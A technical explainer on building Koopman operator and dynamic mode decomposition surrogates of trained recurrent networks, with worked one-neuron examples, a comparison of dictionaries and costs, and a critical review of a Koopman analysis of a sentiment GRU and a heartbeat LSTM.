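# Koopman Operator and Dynamic Mode Decomposition Surrogates for Trained Recurrent Networks

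## What is a Koopman surrogate of a trained recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time. At each step, a fixed nonlinear rule combines the new input with a vector called the hidden state to produce the next hidden state. A Koopman surrogate is a matrix that approximates this rule. It multiplies the values of chosen functions of the hidden state to predict their values one step later. With a good choice of functions, repeated multiplication by the matrix approximates the network's behavior over many steps, which makes it possible to analyze the nonlinear network with linear algebra.

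The idea goes back to 1931, when the mathematician Bernard Osgood Koopman used it to describe the frictionless systems of classical mechanics. The most widely used algorithm, dynamic mode decomposition, came later from fluid dynamics. Colbrook, Drmač and Horning (2025), in *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning*, credit it to Schmid and Sesterhenn. Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, applied the approach to trained recurrent networks and were, as far as they knew, the first to do so.

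### The network as a dynamical system

Write h for the hidden state and x for the input. All the common recurrent architectures then share one form, h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), where F is the update map. In the plain tanh network the update is

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U x(t) + b).

The matrix W weights the old state, U weights the input, b is a constant vector, and tanh maps each entry into the interval from −1 to 1. Training sets W, U and b, which then stay fixed. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes a candidate state in a similar way and then mixes it with the old state, entry by entry, in proportions set by trained gates. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector, the cell state, with gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves it. Its full state consists of both vectors.

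When the input is constant, F is a map from states to states that can be applied repeatedly from any starting state. A fixed point is a state h for which F(h) = h. If all eigenvalues of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of F) at a fixed point have absolute value below 1, small displacements shrink and the fixed point is stable; if any eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, some displacement grows. An attractor is a set of states to which nearby trajectories converge. It can be a stable fixed point, a cycle or a more complicated set. Its basin is the set of all starting states that converge to it.

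One neuron is enough to show all of this. Take a network with a single hidden number, recurrent weight 2 and no input:

h → tanh(2h).

The map has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.9575. Its slope at a fixed point h is 2(1 − h²), which is 2 at zero and about 0.17 at the outer two, so zero is unstable and the outer points are stable. From a starting value of 0.1, the state moves through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854 and 0.936 and settles at about 0.9575. Starting at −0.1 gives the same values with negative signs. The positive numbers form one basin and the negative numbers the other, with zero as the boundary. The number of fixed points depends on the weight. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) proves that a tanh neuron with a weight between 0 and 1 has only one fixed point. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) describes the general case of three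 fixed points, in which the middle one is unstable and the outer two are stable.

This network stores one bit, the sign of its state. Knorozova and Ronca (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, prove that any single tanh neuron with a weight above 1 can work as a flip-flop, the circuit element that holds a bit until a signal changes it. With a weight of 2, their conditions tolerate the most noise when the bit is stored as a state above about 0.71 or below about −0.71. An input of about 2.88 or more, added inside the tanh, then moves any state into the upper range, and an input of about −2.88 or less moves it into the lower range. Inputs smaller than about 0.53 in size cannot move the state out of either range.

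Training produces the same arrangement in larger networks. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) trained a two-unit GRU to hold one bit and found two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. A three-unit GRU trained to hold two bits had four stable fixed points.

### What linearization leaves out

The usual way to analyze a trained network starts from its fixed points. In Sussillo and Barak's procedure, which *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) surveys, the analyst searches numerically for states that minimize ½‖F(h, x) − h‖², half the squared distance the state moves in one step. At each state found, the analyst replaces F with its linearization, F(h) ≈ h\* + J(h − h\*), where h\* is the fixed point and J the Jacobian there. The survey also reports that networks trained on the same task can have the same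 layout of fixed points despite very different weights, which is a good reason to study the layout.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies linearizing the network near a fixed point. As used in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), it guarantees that the nonlinear and linearized dynamics are qualitatively the same near the fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has absolute value exactly 1. The theorem does not give the size of the region where this holds.

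In the one-neuron network, the neighbourhood is small. The linearization at zero, h → 2h, takes 0.1 to 1.6 in four steps, while the network takes it to 0.854 and tanh never exceeds 1. The linearization at the upper fixed point also fails, because it sends every starting state to 0.9575, including the negative ones that the network sends to −0.9575.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, measured the same problem in an LSTM that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They located about 500 approximate fixed points and, at every step, predicted the next hidden state from the linearization at the nearest one. The error was around 10% per step and accumulated until the trajectories diverged, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the LSTM did. Yet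 a linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM's performance. They inferred that the approximation was at fault, not linear models in general. A linear model built another way might therefore do better.

Sometimes a network's fixed points have little to do with its computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate random processes that jump between a few discrete states. Without input, each network's activity converged to a single fixed point. Under random input, it circulated along closed orbits, and linearization at the fixed point explained little of this motion.

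### The Koopman operator

Koopman's approach keeps F as it is and changes what one follows. An observable is any scalar function g of the hidden state: one of its coordinates, the square of a coordinate, the score that the network outputs. The Koopman operator 𝒦 turns an observable into its value one step later:

(𝒦g)(h) = g(F(h)).

For the one-neuron network, 𝒦 turns the observable h² into tanh²(2h). The operator is linear whatever F is, because for any observables g and k and any numbers α and β

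𝒦(αg + βk)(h) = αg(F(h)) + βk(F(h)) = α(𝒦g)(h) + β(𝒦k)(h).

The Koopman description is exact and is not restricted to a neighbourhood. However, 𝒦 acts on a space of functions with infinitely many dimensions, so a computer can only work with a finite approximation. Colbrook and colleagues warn that finite approximations that fail to converge to 𝒦 are often misleading.

Some observables behave especially simply. An eigenfunction is an observable φ, not zero everywhere, that the dynamics multiply by a constant λ, its eigenvalue:

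φ(F(h)) = λφ(h) for every state h.

After t steps, the value of an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ is λᵗ times its starting value. If λ is 0.5, the value halves at each step, and if λ is 1, it never changes. In the one-neuron network, the sign of h is the stored bit, and it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 because the update never changes it. *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, with an eigenvalue equal to the product of their eigenvalues.

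An eigenfunction can describe a whole basin, not just the neighbourhood that a linearization covers. Dabholkar and Barak work out an example for the equation dx/dt = x − x³, which has stable points at ±1 and an unstable one at 0, and is a continuous-time relative of the one-neuron network. The function x/√|1 − x²| grows in proportion to eᵗ along every trajectory that starts away from the stable points, and is zero only at the boundary between the two basins.

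### A nonlinear system that becomes a matrix

For a few systems a finite list of observables is all one needs. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, discuss one with two variables. With convenient numbers filled in, it is

next x₁ = 0.9 x₁

next x₂ = 0.5 x₂ + 0.31 x₁².

The variable x₁ is slow and loses a tenth of its value per step. The variable x₂ is fast: it would halve at each step if the square of x₁ did not push it. That square is the only nonlinear term, so take it as a third observable. Its own update is linear, because (0.9 x₁)² = 0.81 x₁². Now the next value of each of the three observables is a weighted sum of their present values, and the weights form a matrix:

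| Next value of | × x₁ | × x₂ | × x₁² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| x₁² | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The list of observables is called the dictionary, and lifting a state means evaluating all of them at that state. The state (1, 0) lifts to (1, 0, 1). The matrix maps this to (0.9, 0.31, 0.81) and then to (0.81, 0.4061, 0.6561). In this example, the first two entries match the nonlinear system exactly at every step. The matrix and its dictionary together form the surrogate K.

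The eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5, with eigenfunctions x₁, x₁² and x₂ − x₁² respectively. The second eigenvalue and eigenfunction are the squares of the first, as the product rule requires. Since x₂ − x₁² halves at each step, every trajectory converges to the parabola x₂ = x₁². A linearization at the origin drops the x₁² term, so it doesn't capture this parabola.

Brunton and colleagues call it "quite rare" for a system to have a finite dictionary that contains the state and closes in this way. For example, if we add a small multiple of x₂² to the second equation, the dictionary must also include x₂². But the next value of x₂² contains x₂⁴, which must be included too, and so on without end. The same problem arises in the one-neuron network from the first step, because the next value of h is tanh(2h), the next value of tanh(2h) is tanh(2 tanh(2h)), and each is a new function. Networks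 with several attractors present additional obstacles.

A longer dictionary does not always reduce the error. In an example from Mezić and colleagues, x₁ again shrinks by a tenth per step, while x₂ follows a rule containing a sine and two squares. The dictionary 1, x₁, x₁² closes exactly but leaves out x₂. With x₂ added, the worst one-step relative error over all functions the dictionary can express is 4.8%. Adding x₂² as well raises it to 82.3%, because the next value of some weighted sum of x₂² and the other functions lies mostly outside what the dictionary can express. For a trained network, then, K is nearly always an approximation, which practitioners fit by least squares to recorded hidden states.

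### Why people who want proofs want a matrix

Testing runs a network on finitely many inputs, while verification proves that a property holds for every input or state in a given set. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives robustness as a typical property, meaning that small changes to an image do not change its classification. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define soundness and completeness for a verifier, a program that answers true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Soundness is what matters for safety because a sound verifier never certifies a false claim, though it may answer "unknown" so often that it is useless.

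For a recurrent network, the question usually concerns the reachable set, which is all the states the network can occupy at a given time when it starts anywhere in a given initial set. The network is safe if no reachable set touches a forbidden region. This is easy to check in the one-neuron network. If the state starts between 0.1 and 0.5, it never turns negative, because tanh(2h) is positive whenever h is.

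Determining which states a recurrent network can reach is very hard in general. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study recurrent networks without input whose update map is a ReLU network (one whose neurons replace negative values with zero) with at most four neurons per layer. They ask whether any starting state in one box ever reaches another box. If the problem limits the number of steps and writes that limit as a row of tally marks, the question is NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers it efficiently in all cases. If the limit is written in binary, which takes far fewer symbols, the question is NEXP-complete, which is exponentially harder. With no limit, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for all such networks. The proofs use networks built to simulate arbitrary computer programs. A trained network may well be easier to analyze,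 but its small size alone doesn't guarantee that.

Practical verifiers therefore use sound approximations. They enclose each nonlinear function between linear bounds and carry the bounds forward through the network. In a recurrent network, the looseness of these bounds introduces error at every time step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, describe how these errors accumulate until the method fails to certify inputs that are robust.

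A matrix avoids these problems. It maps a polytope (a region with flat faces, such as a box) to another polytope, whose corners can be found by multiplying the original corners by the matrix. A thousand steps can be computed with one matrix power. The eigenvalues determine what happens over unlimited time, where the exact question about the network is undecidable. These advantages also matter for recurrent world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions so that an agent can use the predictions to plan. A planner may run such a model for many steps, so a guarantee about where those runs can go would be useful. Mezić and colleagues list the link between Koopman models and world models among the field's current connections to machine learning.

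A property proved for K, however, carries over to the network only with a bound on how far the two can differ, and the bound has to cover every state in question. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) notes that Koopman linearization speeds up the computation of reachable sets but introduces approximation error. One earlier method that the paper reviews guaranteed only that its sets contained the finitely many trajectories in its data, so the guarantee did not cover starting states that nobody had simulated.

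## How is the surrogate computed from hidden states?

A surrogate comes from a linear regression on pairs of successive hidden states. With the input held fixed, the procedure is:

1. Choose starting states and run the network from each of them for one or more steps.
2. Record every pair of successive states, h and h′ = F(h).
3. Lift both states of each pair.
4. Find the matrix K that best predicts the lifted h′ from the lifted h, in the least-squares sense.
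5. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K.
6. Map the predictions back from lifted states to hidden states.

The pairs of successive hidden states can come from one long run or many short ones. *On Convergence of Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition to the Koopman Operator* (Korda and Mezić, 2017) analyzes extended DMD without assuming that the pairs lie on a single trajectory. If the network's input varies, each pair must also include the input, and a variant called DMD with control fits a separate matrix to the inputs.

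### DMD: the raw state as dictionary

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) takes the coordinates of the hidden state as its observables, so step 3 changes nothing. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the M sampled states, and let Y hold their successors in the same order. For a network with 256 hidden units, both have 256 rows and M columns. DMD looks for the matrix that brings KX as close as possible to Y in total squared error, and the solution is

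K = Y X⁺.

Here X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which does the work of an inverse when a matrix is not square or not invertible. Software obtains it from the singular value decomposition X = U Σ Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ measure how far the samples extend along each direction. Keeping only the r largest singular values gives a smaller matrix,

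K̃ = Uᵣᵀ Y Vᵣ Σᵣ⁻¹,

which acts on the r coordinates Uᵣᵀh instead of on all 256.

The smallest singular values are dropped because the formula divides by them and rounding errors dominate them. Colbrook and colleagues keep only the singular values larger than the largest one times a tolerance. This tolerance is usually a small multiple of the computer's rounding unit. If the sampled states lie close to a ten-dimensional plane, the number of values kept, r, will be about ten however many units the network has.

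An eigenvector b of K̃ with eigenvalue λ gives a mode z = Uᵣb, a pattern of activity across the hidden units that the surrogate multiplies by λ at each step. A trajectory is then approximately a weighted sum of modes,

h(t) ≈ α₁λ₁ᵗz₁ + … + αᵣλᵣᵗzᵣ,

with weights α that a second least-squares fit determines. Not every mode deserves a place in the sum. Colbrook and colleagues describe the use of all computed modes as a common mistake, and in a simulated fluid flow they reconstructed the data from the three modes, out of 26, that satisfied the eigenvalue equation most accurately.

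The DMD surrogate h → Kh always has a fixed point at zero, but a trained network with a bias vector or a constant input usually moves away from zero. To account for this, the analyst can subtract a known fixed point from all the data before fitting K, or add the constant 1 to the observables.

### EDMD: a chosen dictionary

Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014), in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*, extended the method to any finite dictionary and named it extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD). Write the lifted state as a row, Ψ(h) = (ψ₁(h), …, ψ_N(h)). EDMD averages two products over the M pairs:

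G = (1/M) Σₘ Ψ(hₘ)ᵀ Ψ(hₘ)

A = (1/M) Σₘ Ψ(hₘ)ᵀ Ψ(h′ₘ)

K = G⁻¹A.

Entry (i, j) of G is the average of ψᵢ(h)ψⱼ(h), the overlap between two observables at the same step. Entry (i, j) of A is the average of ψᵢ(h)ψⱼ(h′), the overlap between one observable and another a step later. If G has no inverse, the pseudoinverse replaces it. The prediction is Ψ(h′) ≈ Ψ(h)K, so column j of K contains the weights that predict the next value of ψⱼ. When the observables are just the coordinates of h, K is the transpose of the DMD matrix.

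The fit is exact if the dictionary is closed under the dynamics, meaning that each observable's next value is a linear combination of the current observables. Otherwise, K is only the least-squares fit to the samples. The two-variable system with observables x₁, x₂ and x₁² is closed, so any three pairs whose lifted starting states are linearly independent recover its 3 × 3 matrix.

Each eigenvector v of K, with eigenvalue λ, defines a function of the hidden state, φ(h) = Ψ(h)v. At the next hidden state h′, its value is Ψ(h′)v ≈ Ψ(h)Kv = λφ(h), so φ is approximately an eigenfunction of the Koopman operator. The approximation can be poor, and some eigenvalues of K are spurious.

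The hidden state is easiest to recover when the dictionary includes its coordinates, because one can read them off the predicted vector. Otherwise, another least-squares fit expresses the coordinates in terms of the dictionary functions. After a few multiplications by K, the entry for h₁² may no longer equal the square of the entry for h₁, in which case the vector is not the lifted version of any state. Mezić and colleagues describe a common remedy called re-projection, which recovers the state every few steps and lifts it again. This makes the surrogate nonlinear, so the powers and eigenvalues of K no longer describe its behavior.

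The dictionary is still chosen largely by trial and error. Mezić and colleagues compared three dictionaries on the Duffing oscillator, a two-variable system with two stable points. With 25 training pairs, polynomials up to degree four had the lowest average one-step error but predicted poorly over the long term, so a low one-step error is weak evidence that a surrogate will be accurate over many steps. With 225 pairs, sines and cosines or radial bumps improved as the dictionary grew and then levelled off, while higher-degree polynomials fitted even the training data worse.

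### Kernel EDMD: a dictionary nobody writes down

Rich dictionaries become enormous when the state has many coordinates. Kernel EDMD, which Williams, Rowley and Kevrekidis (2014) introduced in *A Kernel-Based Method for Data-Driven Koopman Spectral Analysis*, avoids listing the observables. A kernel k(h, z) is a function of two states that equals the dot product of their lifted versions. For states with two coordinates, take

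k(h, z) = (1 + h₁z₁ + h₂z₂)².

Multiplying out the square gives the dot product of two six-entry vectors, with entries 1, √2h₁, √2h₂, √2h₁h₂, h₁² and h₂² for the state h. Evaluating the kernel directly gives the same number without computing the six entries. With 256 coordinates and the exponent 20, the implicit dictionary has about 10³⁰ observables, but evaluating the kernel takes little more computation than one dot product of two raw states.

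The fit then uses matrices with one row and one column per sample:

G has entries k(hᵢ, hⱼ)

A has entries k(h′ᵢ, hⱼ)

K = G⁻¹A.

This amounts to EDMD with M observables, each a function k(·, hⱼ) centred on one of the samples. An eigenvector v gives the approximate eigenfunction φ(h) = v₁k(h, h₁) + … + v_M k(h, h_M), which one can evaluate at any new state.

Since GK = A, the kernel surrogate reproduces these observables exactly on every training pair whenever G is invertible, whatever the network does elsewhere. A perfect fit to the training pairs therefore doesn't show that the surrogate is accurate, and its accuracy can only be tested on states outside the training data. In practice G is often close to singular, so the analyst discards its smallest singular values, as in DMD.

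In the original test of kernel EDMD, Williams, Rowley and Kevrekidis simulated a reaction-diffusion system with a state of 256 numbers and collected 2,499 snapshot pairs in each of five runs. They used the polynomial kernel of degree 20 and kept 150 singular values. DMD and kernel EDMD both recovered the leading eigenvalues, which were known from the linearization at the fixed point, but the kernel estimates varied less between runs. Kernel EDMD also found eigenvalues that belong to products of the leading eigenfunctions. DMD missed these because the products are not linear functions of the state.

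### Delay coordinates and learned dictionaries

Another way to choose a dictionary is to let the dynamics generate it. Take a single observable g, such as the network's output score, and use its values at N successive steps:

g(h), g(F(h)), g(F(F(h))), …

Each function's next value is the current value of the following function in the list, so only the last function needs fitting. For the one-neuron network with g(h) = h, these are exactly the functions that keep a finite dictionary from closing. Colbrook and colleagues recommend such delay coordinates for high-dimensional systems and for systems whose state can be only partly measured. They also warn that any finite number of delays may be too few. A trained network's full state is available, so partial measurement is not a reason to use delays here. Evaluating the dictionary at a new state requires running the network for N − 1 steps.

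A neural network can also learn the dictionary. *Extended dynamic mode decomposition with dictionary learning* (2017) describes an early method. More recently, *ResKoopNet* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with three hidden layers that takes the state and outputs the observables. Training alternates between solving for K with the dictionary fixed and adjusting the dictionary by gradient descent, so that the computed eigenvalues and eigenfunctions satisfy the eigenvalue equation more closely. The constant 1 and the coordinates of the state always stay in the dictionary. Without them, training could reach zero error with a useless dictionary, such as one in which every observable is constant. The method is slower than plain EDMD because it solves a least-squares problem repeatedly. The surrogate also now contains a neural network of its own, which any guarantee about the surrogate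 has to cover.

### What a 256-unit network requires

A state of 256 units has 32,896 monomials of degree two (products such as h₁h₂ or h₁²) and 2,829,056 of degree three. Adding the constant and the 256 coordinates gives the dictionary sizes in the table. The storage figures assume eight bytes per number.

| Method | Observables | Entries in K | Storage for K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMD | 256 | 65,536 | 0.5 MB |
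| EDMD, up to degree two | 33,153 | 1.1 billion | 8.8 GB |
| EDMD, up to degree three | 2,862,209 | 8.2 trillion | 66 TB |
| Kernel EDMD, 10,000 pairs | 10,000, one per pair | 100 million | 0.8 GB |

For DMD and EDMD, G can be invertible only if the number of pairs, M, is at least the number of observables. An accurate fit requires more pairs, because the error from random sampling shrinks only in proportion to 1/√M.

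The number of operations needed to solve for K grows with the cube of the number of observables. Degree two takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, which one machine can manage, but degree three takes about 2 × 10¹⁹, so the size of the matrix rules it out. Generating the data takes far less computation. One step of a plain tanh network with 256 units takes about 65,000 multiplications, so even 2.9 million pairs take only about 2 × 10¹¹.

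The computation in kernel EDMD grows with the cube of the number of data pairs rather than with the size of the dictionary. Mezić and colleagues point to approximate kernel methods that scale to millions of data points. Another option is to reduce the dimension of the hidden state before building the dictionary. If ten directions from the singular value decomposition capture most of the variation, a dictionary of all monomials up to degree three in those ten coordinates has only 286 functions. However, the next values of the ten coordinates may depend on information the reduction discarded.

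### Five surrogates of one neuron

The network h → tanh(2h) is small enough to follow the fit by hand. With the single observable h, K is one number, and least squares gives

K = average of h·tanh(2h) ÷ average of h².

For states spread uniformly over [−1, 1], the averages are 0.4085 and 0.3333, so K ≈ 1.23. The surrogate multiplies the state by K at every step. Starting at 0.1, the surrogate's state passes 1 at step 12 and grows without limit, while the network's state settles at 0.9575 and can never leave [−1, 1].

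If we sample only after the network has settled, every state is 0.9575 or −0.9575, and tanh(2h) = h at both. The two averages are then equal, so K is exactly 1. This surrogate fits its data perfectly, but it predicts that no state ever moves, which is wrong for every starting state except the fixed points.

Adding the constant 1 to the dictionary lets the surrogate place a fixed point away from zero. On states uniform in [0.5, 1], the fit is

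next h ≈ 0.60 + 0.39h.

The surrogate's fixed point is at about 0.98, close to the true one at 0.9575. Its slope is 0.39, compared with a true slope of 0.17 at the fixed point, because the fit averages over an interval and tanh(2h) is steeper at the lower end. The surrogate describes the network fairly well within [0.5, 1]. Outside that interval, it can converge to the wrong basin, as it does when it starts at −0.5 and ends up at 0.98.

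A larger dictionary does not settle the matter. With observables h and h³ on [−1, 1], the fit is

next h ≈ 1.73h − 0.85h³

next h³ ≈ 0.79h + 0.22h³.

The root-mean-square error of the one-step prediction of h falls from 0.13 to 0.03. But the eigenvalues of K are now 0.97 ± 0.30i, with an absolute value of 1.02, so the prediction oscillates with slowly growing amplitude and a period of about 21 steps. From a starting value of 0.5, the predicted h turns negative at step nine, so the surrogate loses the bit that the network stores indefinitely. Re-projecting after every step restores the bit, because the first formula on its own has stable fixed points near ±0.93. However, that formula is a nonlinear map.

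| Sampled states | Observables | Fitted rule for h | Long-run prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in [−0.1, 0.1] | h | 1.98h | Unbounded growth |
| Uniform in [−1, 1] | h | 1.23h | Unbounded growth |
| Settled states | h | h | No movement |
| Uniform in [0.5, 1] | 1, h | 0.60 + 0.39h | Convergence to 0.98 |
| Uniform in [−1, 1] | h, h³ | 1.73h − 0.85h³ | Growing oscillation |

Three of the rows use the same dictionary and network and differ only in the sampled states, yet the factor ranges from 1 to 1.98. As the sampled states get closer to zero, the factor approaches 2, which is the slope of the linearization at zero.

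### The surrogate depends on where the samples lie

Korda and Mezić prove in general that, for each function in the span of the dictionary, EDMD finds the approximation to its next value that has the smallest mean-square error over the sampled states, among those the dictionary can express. As the number of random samples grows, the average over samples converges to an average over the distribution that produced them, so more data removes the randomness of the fit but not its dependence on that distribution. The distribution would be irrelevant only if the dictionary closed, meaning that it could express the next value of each of its functions exactly.

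Mauroy and Mezić (2024) explain in *Analytic Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition* that as a single trajectory becomes infinitely long, a fit to it depends only on the attractor it approaches and misses the transient motion on the way there. Recording a network's hidden states long after a stimulus has ended produces this kind of surrogate. Samples that have all settled are the extreme case, and they can also leave K undetermined. If every sample is at 0.9575 and the observables are 1 and h, every line through the point (0.9575, 0.9575) fits perfectly, and the pseudoinverse picks one for its small coefficients, regardless of whether it matches the network.

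Mauroy and Mezić's method weakens the dependence for systems with a known fixed point by estimating the Taylor expansion around that point instead of the best average fit. In a small test on a logarithm with ten random samples, their method estimated the third-degree coefficient as 0.334, while ordinary polynomial regression gave 0.262. The true value was 0.333. The surrogate describes the dynamics around one fixed point, so it suits a network with a single attractor better than one with several.

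### A trained network as a source of data

Most Koopman methods were developed for systems that one can only observe. In one example, Williams, Rowley and Kevrekidis used 3,000 noisy snapshots of water flowing past a cylinder and had no true eigenvalues to compare with. A trained network is a far better source of data because its update map is known exactly, each new pair of states takes one evaluation, and the only noise is rounding error. One can also start the network from any state, including states that no input sequence in the training data produced.

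This freedom makes the sampling distribution a design choice. *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (Conradie, Boullé and colleagues, 2026) lists three sampling schemes under which G and A converge to the right averages: independent random states, successive states of a suitable long trajectory, and the points of a numerical integration rule. Kernel EDMD doesn't need any of these schemes to form its matrices, though its accuracy still depends on how well the samples cover the region of interest. All of these options are possible with a network. One can also add samples where the one-step residual is large and test the result on any number of fresh states.

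Sometimes no samples are necessary. Korda and Mezić observe that if the map is known and the integrals behind G and A have closed forms, one can compute K directly. For the plain tanh network this works out neatly. Write its update as h′ = tanh(Wh + c), where c combines the bias and the fixed input, and suppose that the states follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. A standard identity for Gaussian variables (Stein's lemma) then gives the DMD matrix in the limit of infinite data:

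K = D W.

D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the average slope of tanh at each unit, so K depends on the states as well as the network's weights. If the states cluster near zero and c is small, the slopes are close to 1 and K is nearly W. With the same weights but widely spread states, many units saturate, which shrinks the slopes and therefore K.

Unlimited data does not guarantee full coverage of the state space. After one step, every hidden state of a 256-unit tanh network lies in the box where each coordinate is between −1 and 1. A grid with only two values per coordinate would need 2²⁵⁶ points, or about 10⁷⁷. Samples can therefore estimate a surrogate's average error very precisely, but they cannot by themselves rule out a large error at a state that was not sampled.

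## What have linear surrogates shown about trained recurrent networks?

Naiman and Azencot applied their method, Koopman Analysis of Neural Networks (KANN), to a trained network that classifies film reviews and to one that screens heartbeats. *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (Naiman and Azencot, 2023) is a later, published version of this work. It has the same method and main figures but leaves out a calculation of how long the network retains information.

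KANN applies DMD to the hidden states a trained network produces as it reads a batch of sequences. The fit does not use the network's inputs, such as words or voltages. Naiman and Azencot justify this by assuming that an unknown dynamical system generates the inputs, with each input determining the next, and by treating the hidden states as observables of that system. Heartbeat recordings may come close to meeting this assumption, but text does not, because thousands of different words can follow "the". For text, the fitted matrix K can therefore only average over the continuations that occur in the batch.

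### A network that judges film reviews

The first network was a GRU with 256 units, trained on IMDB film reviews. It classified about 87% of the test reviews correctly. Naiman and Azencot recorded its states on 64 reviews, each padded with zeros to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The fitted K had four eigenvalues with an absolute value above 0.99: 0.9999, 0.9965 and the complex pair 0.9942 ± 0.0035i. In the surrogate, the parts of the state that belong to these eigenvalues fade more slowly than the rest.

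To find out what the slow parts do, Naiman and Azencot projected the states onto the corresponding eigenvectors and looked at which words made the projections grow. The projection onto the first two eigenvectors rose at words such as "amazing" and "special", and the one onto the complex pair at "mess", "waste" and "muddled". The eighth eigenvector responded to phrases such as "not bad" and "terribly wrong". They conclude that the first four eigenvectors track positive and negative words. The examples are suggestive, although the word "good" in the positive review had no visible effect.

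They also fed the projected states to the network's own output layer. The first two eigenvectors gave an output below 0.5 for every review in the batch, and the complex pair gave an output above 0.5 for every review. Because each result held for both positive and negative reviews, the test shows that the two pairs push the output in opposite directions, but not that either pair responds to what a review says.

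### What 99% agreement measures

Naiman and Azencot then checked whether K reproduces the network. For each step, they compared the predicted state with the true one and averaged the ratio

‖predicted h − true h‖² / ‖true h‖².

The average was 0.095. Because the ratio is squared, this corresponds to a typical error of about 31% of the state vector's length. The label computed from the predicted state still matched the network's label on more than 99% of the test set.

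In both the preprint and the published version, each prediction starts from the true state that the GRU has computed from the review so far, and K advances it by a single step. A matrix that predicts no change would also agree with the network whenever the classification stays the same from one step to the next, as it usually does late in a review. Comparing K with this matrix would show how much of the 99% comes from the fit. The test also does not measure how errors grow when K is applied repeatedly to its own predictions.

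The padding also makes the test easier. Naiman and Azencot report that fewer than 2% of IMDB reviews reach 800 tokens, so nearly every padded sequence contains at least 200 identical inputs. A network like this one typically settles under constant input, and a state that hardly changes is easy to predict. If the state had settled in half of all steps and those steps contributed no error, the average error over the remaining steps would be 0.19, or about 44% of the length of the state vector.

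### The memory horizon

The preprint converts each eigenvalue into a time. The memory horizon of an eigenvector is the number of steps after which its contribution has shrunk to a small fraction ε of its starting value:

τ(ε) = ln ε / ln |λ|.

With ε = 0.01, the printed eigenvalues give the following horizons.

| Eigenvalue | Absolute value | Steps until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | about 46,000 |
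| 0.9965 | 0.9965 | 1,313 |
| 0.9942 ± 0.0035i | 0.9942 | 793 |

Naiman and Azencot gave a memory horizon above 800 for all four eigenvectors, but the horizon for the complex pair is slightly below 800. Even the most favourable values that round to the printed digits give 799.5. The published version omits the formula and the figure of 800, and describes the four eigenvectors only as having long memory horizons.

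The small discrepancy matters less than how sensitive the largest horizon is to rounding. An eigenvalue printed as 0.9999 could be anywhere between 0.99985 and 0.99995, which puts the horizon between about 31,000 and 92,000 steps, though no sequence in the data is longer than 1,000 steps.

The horizon also describes K running without input, whereas the GRU receives a new word at every step, and any word may overwrite what came before. Padding alone can produce long horizons. If the network settles during the padding into one state after positive reviews and another after negative ones, both states repeat from step to step, so a matrix that fits them must leave both unchanged. Unless one state is a multiple of the other, this gives two eigenvalues of exactly 1, even if the network retains nothing about the review except its sentiment. Refitting K without the padded steps would show whether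 the slow eigenvalues come from the review's words or from the padding.

### One line or four directions?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a line attractor in their sentiment network. The network's state moves along this line of approximate fixed points as the network tallies positive words against negative ones. Naiman and Azencot present their four slow eigenvalues as a generalization of this result, in which the attracting set has more than one dimension and the eigenvectors split it into parts with separate meanings.

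But the two counts measure different things. The earlier analysis used the Jacobian at individual fixed points, where a line attractor shows up as one eigenvalue near 1. KANN fits a single matrix to all the states, with no constant term. A straight line of fixed points can be written as a + sb, where a is one state on the line, b is its direction and s is any number. A matrix that leaves every point on the line unchanged must leave both a and b unchanged. If the line does not pass through zero, the matrix therefore has two eigenvalues of 1, even though the attractor is one-dimensional. If the line curves so that its points span four dimensions, the matrix has four eigenvalues of 1.

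Four slow eigenvalues are thus compatible with a single curved line. The count also depends on the cutoff, since raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 would leave only two. The KANN result still shows that the slowly changing part of the recorded states extends in several directions, which a local analysis at one fixed point would miss.

### A network that screens heartbeats

The second network was an LSTM with 64 hidden units that compresses a heartbeat recording of 140 time steps. Another LSTM reconstructs the recording from the compressed version. The pair was trained only on normal beats, so it reconstructs abnormal ones badly. A reconstruction error above 26 marks a beat as abnormal, and this rule classified 98.6% of the test set correctly.

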